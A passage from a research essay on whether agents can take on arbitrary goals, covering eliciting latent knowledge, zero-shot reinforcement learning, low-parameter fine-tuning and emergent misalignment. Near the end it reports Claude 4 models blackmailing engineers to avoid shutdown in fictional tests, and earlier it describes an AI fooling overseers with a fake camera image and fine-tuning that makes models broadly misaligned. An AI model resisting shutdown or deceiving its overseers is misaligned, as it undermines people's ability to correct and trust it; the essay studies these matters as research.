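An agent that does keep its goal needs something that reads the state of its new world model and reports on diamonds. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault in which an AI guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the AI follows a given plan, and people judge the plan by the forecast. A plan that puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera would pass. People therefore need a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to report whether the diamond is still in the room. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem of mapping between an AI's model and a human's as closely related to ontology identification.

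The reporter could be a direct translator, which computes the diamond's location from the predictor's variables, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan. Both give the right answer when people can see what is happening, but the human simulator gives the wrong answer in the screen example.

Suppose a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. A simple direct translator can check the points one by one until it finds the diamond. If the predictor divides a vault of 300 cubic metres into cubes ten centimetres across, the translator has 300,000 points to check. If the cubes are one centimetre across, it has 300 million. The smaller cubes don't make the translator's program longer, but it may take a thousand times as long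 to run.

The program could also get longer. Christiano and colleagues consider how a translator would count the people in a room using a predictor's model of low-level physics. As the predictor moves from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields, the translator may need increasingly complex functions to find the people. They see no obvious limit on its complexity, although they grant that the example is unrealistic and couldn't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. The human simulator's size depends only on the complexity of the human's model, so it stays the same.

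This complicates the claim that the overhead is constant. The description-length bound limits the bits an agent needs to keep its old goal, but those bits don't include a way to find diamonds in the new model. An agent can avoid that extra work by using its old ontology to interpret the sense data it expects, as the human simulator does. The overhead is then constant, but the agent will count a picture of a diamond on a screen as a diamond.

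The growing translator is only a possibility. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if it fails in any plausible situation. They also suggest that the running time might not be a problem, because the predictor has already inferred most of what is happening. A translator that reuses those results may have an advantage over a human simulator, which has to start reasoning from scratch, and this advantage might even increase as the predictor grows. Natural latents offer a similar but limited hope, since they can guarantee that the new model contains the information but not that it is quick to extract.

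Later work has not removed the worry. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the report, traces all its counterexamples to a mismatch between the predictor's ontology and the human's. The center then turned to the less direct approach of explaining why a model normally behaves as it does and checking whether that explanation also applies in a new case. If the predictor usually forecasts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond, a forecast that depends on a screen should be detectable, perhaps without a complete translation. The center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies the search for such explanations as the main technical risk, because there is no simple reason to expect it to be tractable.

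According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the current aim is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running it on random samples would. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director makes mechanistic explanations the main focus for the next six months. This work is progress towards understanding trained networks, but success would not by itself show how fast a translator has to grow. In 2026, Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

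### Once per shift or once per decision

Two costs are involved here, because an agent has to find a translator and then use it. Let C be the computation needed to find one after a shift, and t the computation needed to apply it to one predicted outcome. An agent that goes through n shifts and evaluates N outcomes spends

nC + Nt

on translation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten shifts, that each search takes 10¹⁵ operations, and that the agent evaluates 10¹² outcomes at a million operations each. It spends 10¹⁶ operations on finding translators and 10¹⁸ on using them. If predicting each outcome takes 100 million operations, the searches add 0.01 per cent to the cost of prediction and the use of the translators adds 1 per cent. If the agent evaluates a hundred times as many outcomes between the same ten shifts, the searches add only 0.0001 per cent, but using the translators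 still adds 1 per cent.

How the overhead changes with a larger predictor depends on how t grows. In the vault, a finer grid gives both the predictor and the translator a thousand times as many points to process, so if the compute each needs rises in proportion, the overhead stays at 1 per cent. That is small enough to pass Yudkowsky's test for orthogonality, but it fails Christiano's stricter test, which requires the overhead to approach zero. If a tenfold increase in compute for prediction came with a twentyfold increase for translation, the overhead would double to 2 per cent, and it would double again with the next tenfold increase. If translation needed only five times as much compute, the overhead would halve each time.

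An agent can also do some of the computation once after each shift instead of at every decision. It could use the slow translator to label many examples, then use them to train a fast diamond detector that works directly with the new model's variables. Planning with the detector might then add almost no computation per outcome, and the agent would need to train a new one only after the next shift.

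A maximiser looks for the outcomes with the highest scores, and some of those will be the detector's mistakes. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* gives the example of a diamond maximiser whose goal is a learned model of diamonds. It fills the universe with the most easily made things that the model classifies as diamonds. An agent could guard against this by running the slow translator on only its highest-scoring plans. A thousand such checks at a million operations each would take a billion operations, far fewer than translating every outcome. But if all thousand plans turned out to produce fakes, the agent would have to retrain its detector and search again.

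The remaining unknown is n, the number of shifts. If physics has a final theory and the agent finds it, the agent will stop making discoveries about what matter consists of. But *Ontology identification* predicts that an agent will find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics, and each of these could also require a new translator. An agent could make these shifts less frequent by keeping a stable variable for diamonds and connecting every new representation to it, but then it would not always use the most efficient representation.

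*Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* describes translation into ontologies beyond human understanding as much harder than translation from cruder ones, and proposes an experiment that could help measure the difficulty. Researchers would train an agent to play a video game, then change the rules to add possibilities missing from its ontology. They would train a second agent on the new version, translate the first agent's goals for it, and see how well those goals hold up when the second agent acts on them. Repeating this with second agents of different ability would show whether translation gets harder as the gap between the agents widens.

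## One learned representation, many rewards: which goals a trained agent can serve

No translation could give a worm with 302 neurons the goal of getting a job, because nothing in the worm represents work or pay. The 2026 essay *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, which uses this example, also conjectures that selection shapes an animal's world model to suit its goals, so that the animal comes to represent whatever helps it leave offspring. Understanding employment would not help a worm reproduce.

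The worm either has a concept or lacks it, so the example can't show how much a partly missing concept hurts performance. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents with numerical rewards, gives a more exact answer. Some of these agents learn a set of features before they receive a goal. Researchers can then calculate how well the features serve a given goal and check the result by experiment.

### Learning first, getting the goal later

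A reward function r gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Ordinary training produces a policy for one reward function, and a new reward requires new training. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that an agent could in principle serve any reward immediately if it had already learned the best policy for every possible reward, up to some precision. The number of rewards would be impossibly large, so a practical method has to share what it learns between rewards.

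Successor features do this by separating the forecast from the reward. Suppose the agent describes each state s by a list of d features, φ(s), such as the number of boxes on the dock and the robot's distance from its charger. The successor features of an action a in state s are the discounted totals of these features that the agent expects to see afterwards, if it continues with a given policy:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γ φ(s₂) + γ² φ(s₃) + … ]

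Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w, then the expected total reward is the same weighted sum of the successor features, ψ·w. An agent that has learned ψ can therefore evaluate an action for a new reward with d multiplications. It also needs a policy to follow, so training covers a family of policies, each optimal for its own weights w. To take on a new goal, the agent receives the rewards for a sample of states, finds the best-fitting weights by linear regression, and follows the policy for those weights. If training was perfect and the fit is exact, that policy is optimal.

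Each new goal then takes very little extra computation. Touati and colleagues used 50 features for most tasks and 10,000 states with known rewards, so the regression takes about 10,000 × 50², or 25 million, multiplications. An ordinary computer can do this in well under a second, and the agent needs to do it only once per goal.

Someone still has to choose the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoided that choice with forward-backward representations, which learn the features and the forecasts together. One network computes F(s, a, z), which summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy labelled z. Another computes B(s′), which summarises the ways of reaching a state s′. Training adjusts both so that

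M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

where M is the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits discounted, and ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. Given a reward, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over the data, and the result is the label z of the policy to follow. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal for any reward at all.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of a state and an action. A grid with 1,000 positions and five actions needs 5,000, and a continuous world needs infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features in B, and the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with those features as zero. Designers sometimes narrow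 the features on purpose. Touati and Ollivier, for example, trained B on the agent's position alone in experiments with the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Their agent could pursue goals about where to be, but it could not represent goals about anything else on the screen.

### The price of a missing feature

Touati and Ollivier also put a limit on how much an agent can lose when its features don't fit a goal. Suppose the best-fitting weighted sum of features misses the true reward by at most ε in any state. The policy that is optimal for the fitted reward then falls short of the best possible policy by at most

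2ε/(1 − γ)

Switching from the true reward to the fitted one changes any policy's expected total by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the fitted reward understates the best policy's total by this amount and overstates another policy's total by the same amount.

Three states are enough to show the worst case. Suppose an agent can move freely between A, B and C or stay where it is, and its training data contains each state equally often. The agent's first feature equals 1 in A and B, and its second equals 1 only in C. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in a state with a reward of 1 collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10.

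| True reward in A, B, C | Best fit in A, B, C | Largest error ε | Greatest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | 10 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 20 |

When only A has a reward, the fitted reward is one half in both A and B, so the agent has no reason to prefer A. If it settles in B, it misses out on all 10 units. When B also carries a penalty, the reward and penalty cancel, and the fitted reward is zero everywhere. The agent might then settle in B and collect −10 units instead of 10. A third feature that equals 1 only in A removes the loss in both cases, because each reward is then an exact weighted sum of the features.

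For the warehouse robot, A and B could be two arrangements of the dock that differ only in whether a married couple's boxes touch. The robot's cameras may show the difference clearly, and its motors may be able to produce either arrangement. The robot lacks only a quantity in its learned representation that could express a reward for one arrangement over the other.

An agent can also pursue a goal perfectly when the features fit its reward badly. In Touati and Ollivier's example, an agent on a circular track can move one stop left or right, or stay put, and the two features are the sine and cosine of its angle. Suppose the track has 100 stops, and one has a reward of 1 while the rest have none. The best fit is a shallow wave that reaches 0.02 at the goal, so ε is 0.98. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 19.6, nearly twice the maximum possible return of 10. But the wave peaks at the goal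 and falls symmetrically on both sides, so an agent that climbs it takes the shortest route and loses nothing. The same is true wherever the goal is, so two features are enough for all 100 goals.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a finer bound that accounts for such cases. It multiplies ε by the difference in how often the two policies visit each state, summed over all states. On the track, both policies go to the same places, so the loss is zero however poor the fit. Each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the summed difference can't exceed 2/(1 − γ), and using that maximum gives the older bound.

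### What trained agents achieve

In 2022, Touati and colleagues tested 11 methods on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. The agents had to reach goals in a maze or make a two-legged walker, a cheetah or a four-legged robot do things like stand, run and jump. The researchers also trained a separate agent for each task on the same recorded data. Agents with forward-backward representations, which saw no rewards during training, averaged 81 per cent of the single-task agents' scores, and 85 per cent on one of the three sets of recordings. The best version of successor features averaged 74 per cent.

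A position in the maze is a pair of coordinates, x and y, and several methods seem to have learned features that did little more than copy them. Agents trained with these methods failed to reach their goals. A weighted sum of x and y is always highest at the edge of the maze, so it can't express the goal of reaching a point in the middle. Touati and colleagues conclude that successor features can fail even when they represent the state perfectly well.

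Researchers now often test methods on a set of 65 tasks. Twenty come from DMC and involve controlling simulated bodies. The other 45 come from OGBench, where agents find their way through mazes, solve puzzles or move objects with a robot arm. *TD-JEPA* (2025) introduced a method that learns by predicting the features of future states and gives optimal policies for rewards that are weighted sums of its features. The method averaged a return of 661 on DMC and a success rate of 38.0 per cent on OGBench. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) added one line of code, which raised these figures to 714 and 48.4 per cent, among the highest so far.

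The added line encourages the agent to describe each state with a few strongly active features instead of many weak ones. Many of these tasks reward fewer than 1 per cent of the recorded steps. Regression gives some weight to every feature, including irrelevant ones that happen to coincide with the few rewards in the sample. The fitted reward then spreads out around the goal, and some agents get stuck before reaching it. With fewer active features, the fitted reward has a sharper peak.

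Tu and colleagues improved results by changing only the weights that represent a goal, leaving the features and policies as they were. Ordinary regression mostly fits the many states without a reward, so they adjusted the weights to raise the fitted rewards of goal states above those of other states. In their runs on OGBench, success with TD-JEPA's features rose from 32.6 to 45.3 per cent, and the adjustment took less than a second per goal. The agents already had the features and skills for many of the tasks they had been failing, and had failed them because of how researchers translated the goal into weights.

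More features can make this translation worse. Tu and colleagues trained agents with different numbers of features on one of the mazes and kept the number of reward samples fixed. Ordinary regression had a success rate of 74.3 per cent with 50 features but only 9.2 per cent with 500. Their own method still reached 79.6 per cent with 500. In the three-state example, an extra feature could only help, because the agent knew the reward of every state. An agent that has to estimate the reward from samples can mistake chance patterns for part of its goal, and a richer ontology gives it more such patterns to fit. Touati and Ollivier's bound on this error grows with √(d/N), where d is the number of features and N is the number of samples. Other things being equal, ten times as many features require ten times as many samples to keep the bound the same.

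The gap between these scores and perfect ones is therefore a poor measure of how much missing features lower performance. Part of the gap comes from training. Zheng and colleagues trained a forward-backward representation for 100,000 steps in a world with only three states and three actions, but it didn't converge on the right answer. A simpler version, which learns forecasts only for the policy that collected the data, did converge, and it scored 24 per cent better on average across ten harder domains. Scores also vary between papers. TD-JEPA averages 785 on the walker tasks in one set of published results but 316 in Zheng and colleagues' own implementation.

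Tu and colleagues came closer to measuring how much performance an agent loses by learning without a goal. They compared two agents on OGBench that used the same type of representation. One received its goal as a reward after training and succeeded in 39.1 per cent of attempts. The other was trained from the start to reach goals and succeeded in 37.7 per cent. The first did better at several of the mazes, and the second at some of the robot-arm tasks. On average, learning without a goal did not reduce the success rate, at least for goals of this kind.

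### What flexibility costs

Beren Millidge argued in *Orthogonality is expensive* that an agent planning afresh at every step can serve any reward its world model can express, while a learned policy takes much less computation to run but is tied to the reward it was trained on. With five possible actions, looking ten steps ahead means considering up to 5¹⁰ sequences, or almost ten million, for each decision. Good planners skip most of these, but they still have to search again at every step.

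A learned policy avoids the search by using regularities in a particular task, and each decision takes one pass through a network. Millidge thinks this trade-off is worthwhile for an agent with one job or a few similar ones. He expects different systems to settle at different points between the extremes, as people and current neural networks do, and thinks the future depends on how much efficiency a system loses by being more general. A few general systems could do everything if the loss is small, but there may be many specialists if it is large.

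Successor features reduce the trade-off between the flexibility of planning and the speed of a single-purpose policy. An agent with 50 features can compare five actions with 250 multiplications and a few passes through a network, whatever its current goal. This flexibility requires more training, because the agent learns a family of policies instead of one, and it extends only to rewards that are weighted sums of the agent's features.

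In *ABI*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) found another intermediate approach, which takes some extra computation at every decision but far less than a full search. They started with a policy that only imitates recorded behaviour and, without changing it, added a separate network trained without rewards. This network evaluates the short action sequences that the policy proposes, adjusts them towards the goal and picks the best of five. The method raised the average return on DMC from 58.4 to 655.2 and success on OGBench from 3.0 to 38.6 per cent. Yao and colleagues also noticed that a short list of features can be too imprecise to represent a goal confined to a small region well, and for some tasks they replaced the weighted sum with an estimate of how likely the agent is to reach each of a set of stored states.

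Millidge cites the original deep Q-learning, which trained a single network end to end to predict future reward, as a system that learns only what bears on its reward. An agent trained only on a reward of 1 in A and B and 0 in C could end up with only the two features in the three-state example. If its owner later wanted it in A and not in B, its features would not distinguish the two states, and it would have to learn the difference from new data. Training on many varied goals protects against this. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can reliably achieve such goals must have learned how its environment behaves.

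Features can also disappear when training involves no reward. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the features of the next state. A network can do this perfectly by giving every state the same features. Theirs didn't go that far, but the features of different states became more alike as training continued, which shrinks the set of rewards the agent can serve. Adding a penalty for similarity stopped the features from becoming more alike and improved the agents' scores. So training an agent to predict doesn't guarantee a rich set of features if the agent also learns the features it has to predict.

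Millidge's argument is about orthogonality at runtime, his term for one agent's ability to switch between arbitrary goals while it is operating. He distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, which says that someone could build an agent for any given goal. When readers objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns only design, he agreed that his subject needed another name, perhaps "well-factoredness". A policy that works for only one reward is consistent with the thesis if someone can train an equally good policy for any other reward. But the difficulties he describes still matter to anyone who wants to give an existing agent a new goal.

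### Can the agent learn what it lacks?

A defender of strong orthogonality can reply that a capable agent will learn the feature it needs. In the three-state example, the agent could notice that a feature was missing, because half the reward samples from what looks like one kind of state would be 1 and half would be 0, and no choice of weights could fit both. It could then look for a difference between A and B, add a feature for it and learn to forecast that feature. It would need to do this only once, and the regression for later goals would take hardly any longer.

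The reply assumes that the agent can find out what the reward is. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot (2026) points out that these methods usually start from a set of states with known rewards, which nobody can prepare in advance if the reward is, for example, a user's reaction. The agent then has to try things and see what reward it gets, like the people who offer the alien one object after another to find out what a glorp is. Bagot proposes exploring with the policies the agent already has. This works best if those policies lead to states that differ in reward, but an agent that treats A and B as the same has no particular reason to visit both.

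Experiments on learning the missing part later have had mixed results. Jajoo and colleagues cite improvements of 10 to 40 per cent from adapting such agents after they receive a reward. Tu and colleagues tried two methods of adaptation, giving agents 20 practice episodes per task. One method, which is close to what the reply proposes, trains a small extra network to make up for the part of the reward that the features miss. Averaged over five types of features, its success rate was 20.8 per cent and the other method's was 27.7 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent for the same agents without any practice. Twenty episodes is very little practice, though, and results from a simulated robot are weak evidence about a superintelligence. Language models, which developers often fine-tune for new purposes, provide evidence from more capable systems.

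An unusual goal can again require extra learning when the environment changes. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents of this kind adapt to new rewards in a fixed environment but fail across environments. Their forecasts depend on how the world responds to actions, so if boxes become heavier or the floor more slippery, the robot has to relearn what its actions lead to. But it would have to do this for ordinary goals too, so the only extra learning is the part that concerns the unusual goal's own features.

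*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues that however much an agent learns, it always leaves something out, because it has to compress a world larger than itself. For example, a hundred different boxes can stand in 200 places in more than 10²¹⁶ arrangements, and an exact forward-backward representation would need at least one dimension per arrangement. No physical agent could store that many, so every agent's features fail to fit almost all possible rewards over those arrangements.

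The compression argument shows that no agent can be ready for every goal. It doesn't show that some ordinary goal is beyond every agent, because different agents can leave out different things. One robot could learn about marriages and ignore the colour of labels, while another does the opposite. The goals beyond every agent are those that are too large themselves, such as one that assigns a separate random value to each of the 10²¹⁶ arrangements, and Armstrong's restriction to goals of feasible complexity already excludes them. The argument therefore counts against orthogonality at runtime but hardly affects orthogonality in design.

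An agent with limited room has to give something up to store a feature that only its goal requires. If all features are the same size, one feature takes up 2 per cent of the space in an agent with 50 features, and 0.0001 per cent in an agent with a million. The loss in ability could be smaller still, because the agent can drop whichever feature is least useful to it. The share of space stays negligible as agents grow, unless the goal needs more features as the world model becomes more detailed. The marriage rule needs only one feature, the number of touching pairs of boxes sent by married couples. To keep this number up to date, the robot has to look up who sent each box it puts down and who sent the few boxes next to it.

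## Giving a trained language model a new goal: measured costs

A large language model represents much more of the world than a robot with 50 features does, because it learns from a large share of what people have written. It has concepts for marriage, phlogiston and the edge of the earth before anyone gives it a task. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word of a text, a stage called pre-training. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Experiments on fine-tuning can therefore show how much training a new objective takes once the model already has a world model.

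The requirements for acquiring a goal include the examples and computation used in fine-tuning and the number of parameters it adjusts. Holding the goal afterwards may, for example, slow the model's decisions, weaken its abilities or require repeated training to keep the goal from changing. Many experiments measure none of these directly and report only how well the model performs a task. They can show whether a model behaves as if it pursues an objective for its own sake, but not whether it actually does.

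### Thirteen trained numbers

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights or parameters, by which it multiplies its input in one layer after another. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each table W as it is and trains two much thinner tables, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights. In the smallest version, known as rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. After training, developers can permanently add AB to W. The result is the same size as W, so the model produces each word as quickly as before. The new objective then adds no further computation unless it leads the model to write longer answers.

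Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers training needs to adjust. They trained a short list v of d numbers, and a fixed random projection P spread its effect over all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(v)

Here θ₀ stands for the pre-trained weights and θ for the new ones. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable parameters, d, at which the model reaches 90 per cent of the accuracy it would get from ordinary fine-tuning. To judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, the early language model BERT-Base needed 1,608 parameters, while the larger and better trained RoBERTa-Large needed 207. To judge whether two questions mean the same, BERT-Base needed 8,030 and RoBERTa-Large needed 774.

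Aghajanyan and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling for each task, although pre-training used no data from any of them. They interpret d as the description length of a task given the pre-trained model (the 207 numbers fit in less than a kilobyte), which makes d an experimental counterpart of K(G | W).

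The threshold is lenient. A model that would reach 85 per cent accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning has to reach only 76.5 per cent, and random guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent. The comparison of sizes also used existing models that their developers had trained differently. But newer work has found the same trend in much larger models, with even fewer trained parameters.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, at mathematical word problems. They rewarded the model whenever its final answer was right. Training 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent.

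TinyLoRA finds the few directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly (two in the main experiments). The trained numbers determine, through fixed random matrices, how to remix those directions. Many weight matrices can share the same trained numbers. This design leaves little room for adding a new concept.

The larger of two Qwen models also needed fewer trained numbers on a harder collection of six mathematical tests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score from 32.7 to 48.0 per cent for the model with 3 billion weights, and from 40.3 to 55.2 per cent for the model with 7.6 billion. The table gives the share of these improvements that smaller updates achieved.

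| Model | 13–16 numbers | 49–63 numbers | 196–252 numbers | 392–504 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 29% | 47% | 80% | 88% |
| 7.6 billion weights | 66% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

The larger model did better in every column, even though its updates were slightly smaller. Morris and colleagues suggest that a handful of numbers may be enough to train models with trillions of weights for many tasks. If so, larger models would need fewer bits to acquire an objective. This is a stronger result than the constant-overhead reply requires.

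A small update can still take a lot of computation to find. The model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three rounds, writing 90,000 solutions to produce a 26-byte update. Objectives that need more trained numbers may also need more data. Aghajanyan and colleagues prove that the gap between a model's error on m training examples and its error on new examples of the same kind is at most of the order of √(d/m). The number of examples needed to guarantee a small gap therefore grows with d, as it does for reward features. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on TinyLoRA to derive similar guarantees for reinforcement learning.

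How a trainer conveys an objective also matters. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions instead of rewarding its own, it reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120. They attribute this to the many irrelevant details in written solutions, which the model can't distinguish from the relevant ones. A reward for a right answer provides at most one bit of information per attempt, all of it about the objective.

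These experiments measure how much a model must be changed to acquire a behaviour, but the behaviour may not have been very new. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and had to change only its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. If so, it would use extra computation on every problem to be more accurate, not because its goal was unusual. Some of the gain may also reflect the test conditions, since the untrained model scored 76 per cent on the word problems in one set-up and 88 per cent in another. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. All the tasks were mathematical, and Morris and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to other fields.

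### Bad medical advice and nothing else

Language models fine-tuned on harmful examples from one subject often begin to behave badly on other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A small update can cause it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it by adding rank-1 adapters, which are small tables of weights, to nine layers of a model with 14 billion weights.

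In 2025 the same two lead researchers, Soligo and Turner, tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally (*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*). After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice in about 60 per cent of its answers to medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. They then tried mixing in good advice on other subjects. The misalignment still spread when one example in six was bad. When they added enough good advice to stop the spread completely, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

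They succeeded by adding a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for any change in the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow objective fitted into an adapter of the same size as the general one, so it takes no more computation per word.

Soligo and Turner then investigated why training prefers general misalignment. They measured efficiency by scaling each adapter up and down and recording the model's loss, which is high when the model considers the training answers improbable. The general version had a lower loss than the narrow one even when each was at its best size, and its best size was usually smaller. To measure stability, they mixed each adapter x with random noise y at right angles to it:

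x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

The narrow model's loss increased faster as ε rose. After further training on the bad medical advice without the penalty, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

In this experiment, "efficiency" helps explain which of two objectives a model acquires when both fit the data, not how well the model pursues its goal after training. Without the penalty, the training data contained only bad medical advice and no information about how the model should answer other questions. The test of continued training comes closer to measuring what it takes to hold a goal, because a model that kept learning from such data would need the penalty the whole time to keep the narrow objective. But the test doesn't show that this objective would fade if the model learned something unrelated.

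Readers of the post suggested that the loss differs because a narrowly misaligned model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and some questions are unclear, such as one about a pain in the jaw. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer, so a few answers with very low probability can raise the average loss a lot. In an invented example, the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is 0.69. The narrow model gives bad answers a probability of 0.6 for the 95 per cent of medical questions it correctly identifies and 0.001 for the rest. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.83.

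If this explanation is right, the extra difficulty comes from the condition "if the question is medical" rather than from any trouble understanding medicine. One commenter reported that changing a model's whole personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary rule, such as giving good answers only when the user supplies a password. The marriage rule in the warehouse is also conditional, since boxes may touch unless a married couple sent them.

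The explanation doesn't account for the link between bad medical advice and bad political opinions, which seems to come partly from pre-training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried 29 learning schedules, and none improved behaviour on other subjects while keeping the training loss as low. According to *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changes a model's weights in similar directions. These results suggest that the models already represent something like general bad behaviour, and that fine-tuning uses that representation.

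The exact rates of misalignment are less certain. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the questions in the standard test substantially changes how much misalignment it detects. According to the paper, this effect explains much of the disagreement over whether harmless training data prevents misalignment.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model may also lack the concept that a new objective requires, even if its predictions are excellent. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in systems outside its training data.

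In Newton's mechanics, the next position of a planet follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer relied on these quantities when it learned something new. They created 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a simple function of these quantities, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for very similar ones.

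They also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. After training on 1 per cent of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, a program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law from that method's predictions every time.

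The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the model couldn't have learned a light planet's mass from its orbit, because that mass has almost no effect on the orbit. This made part of the test harder than it looks. Vafa and colleagues gave the model two true forces from each test system, which partly makes up for this. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range, and the model's predictions still implied a wrong formula.

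Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with the board game Othello. They took a transformer that had been trained on 20 million games and chose legal moves about 90 per cent of the time, and fine-tuned it on small datasets that gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1. A model that represents games by their board positions should give the same label to move sequences that lead to the same position, and should often give different labels to different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. An identical network without pre-training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

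The Othello models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This is enough to predict legal moves, but winning depends on having more pieces at the end. One of the new tasks was to judge which colour had more pieces, and models that made better use of the board tended to do better at such tasks. A model can therefore learn to play legal Othello without a convenient representation of what it means to win.

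These experiments measure task performance after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, which is only indirect evidence of how hard it is for a model to acquire a goal. They don't show how many more examples the models would have needed. They also don't test whether a model that had learned to predict forces would be worse at pursuing a goal about them.

The results support the claim that a learned ontology makes some goals easier to adopt than others. The orbit model could easily have been given a goal about where planets will be, but a goal about gravitational forces would have required it to learn a new quantity. The results also count against the assumption that good prediction leads every agent to the same ontology, because the model predicted orbits about as well as a physicist would without using a physicist's variables.

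The design of a network can also change what it learns. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed, which the original transformer experiment left open. The transformer also learned only from orbital data. A general language model's training text covers gravity, so its trainers could refer to the concept instead of teaching it from scratch.

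### Which lessons carry over

Teaching a language model to act on human values can be difficult, even though so much of its training text is about them that they should be easier for it to represent than an arbitrary rule. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training such behaviour away. Its main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three types of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

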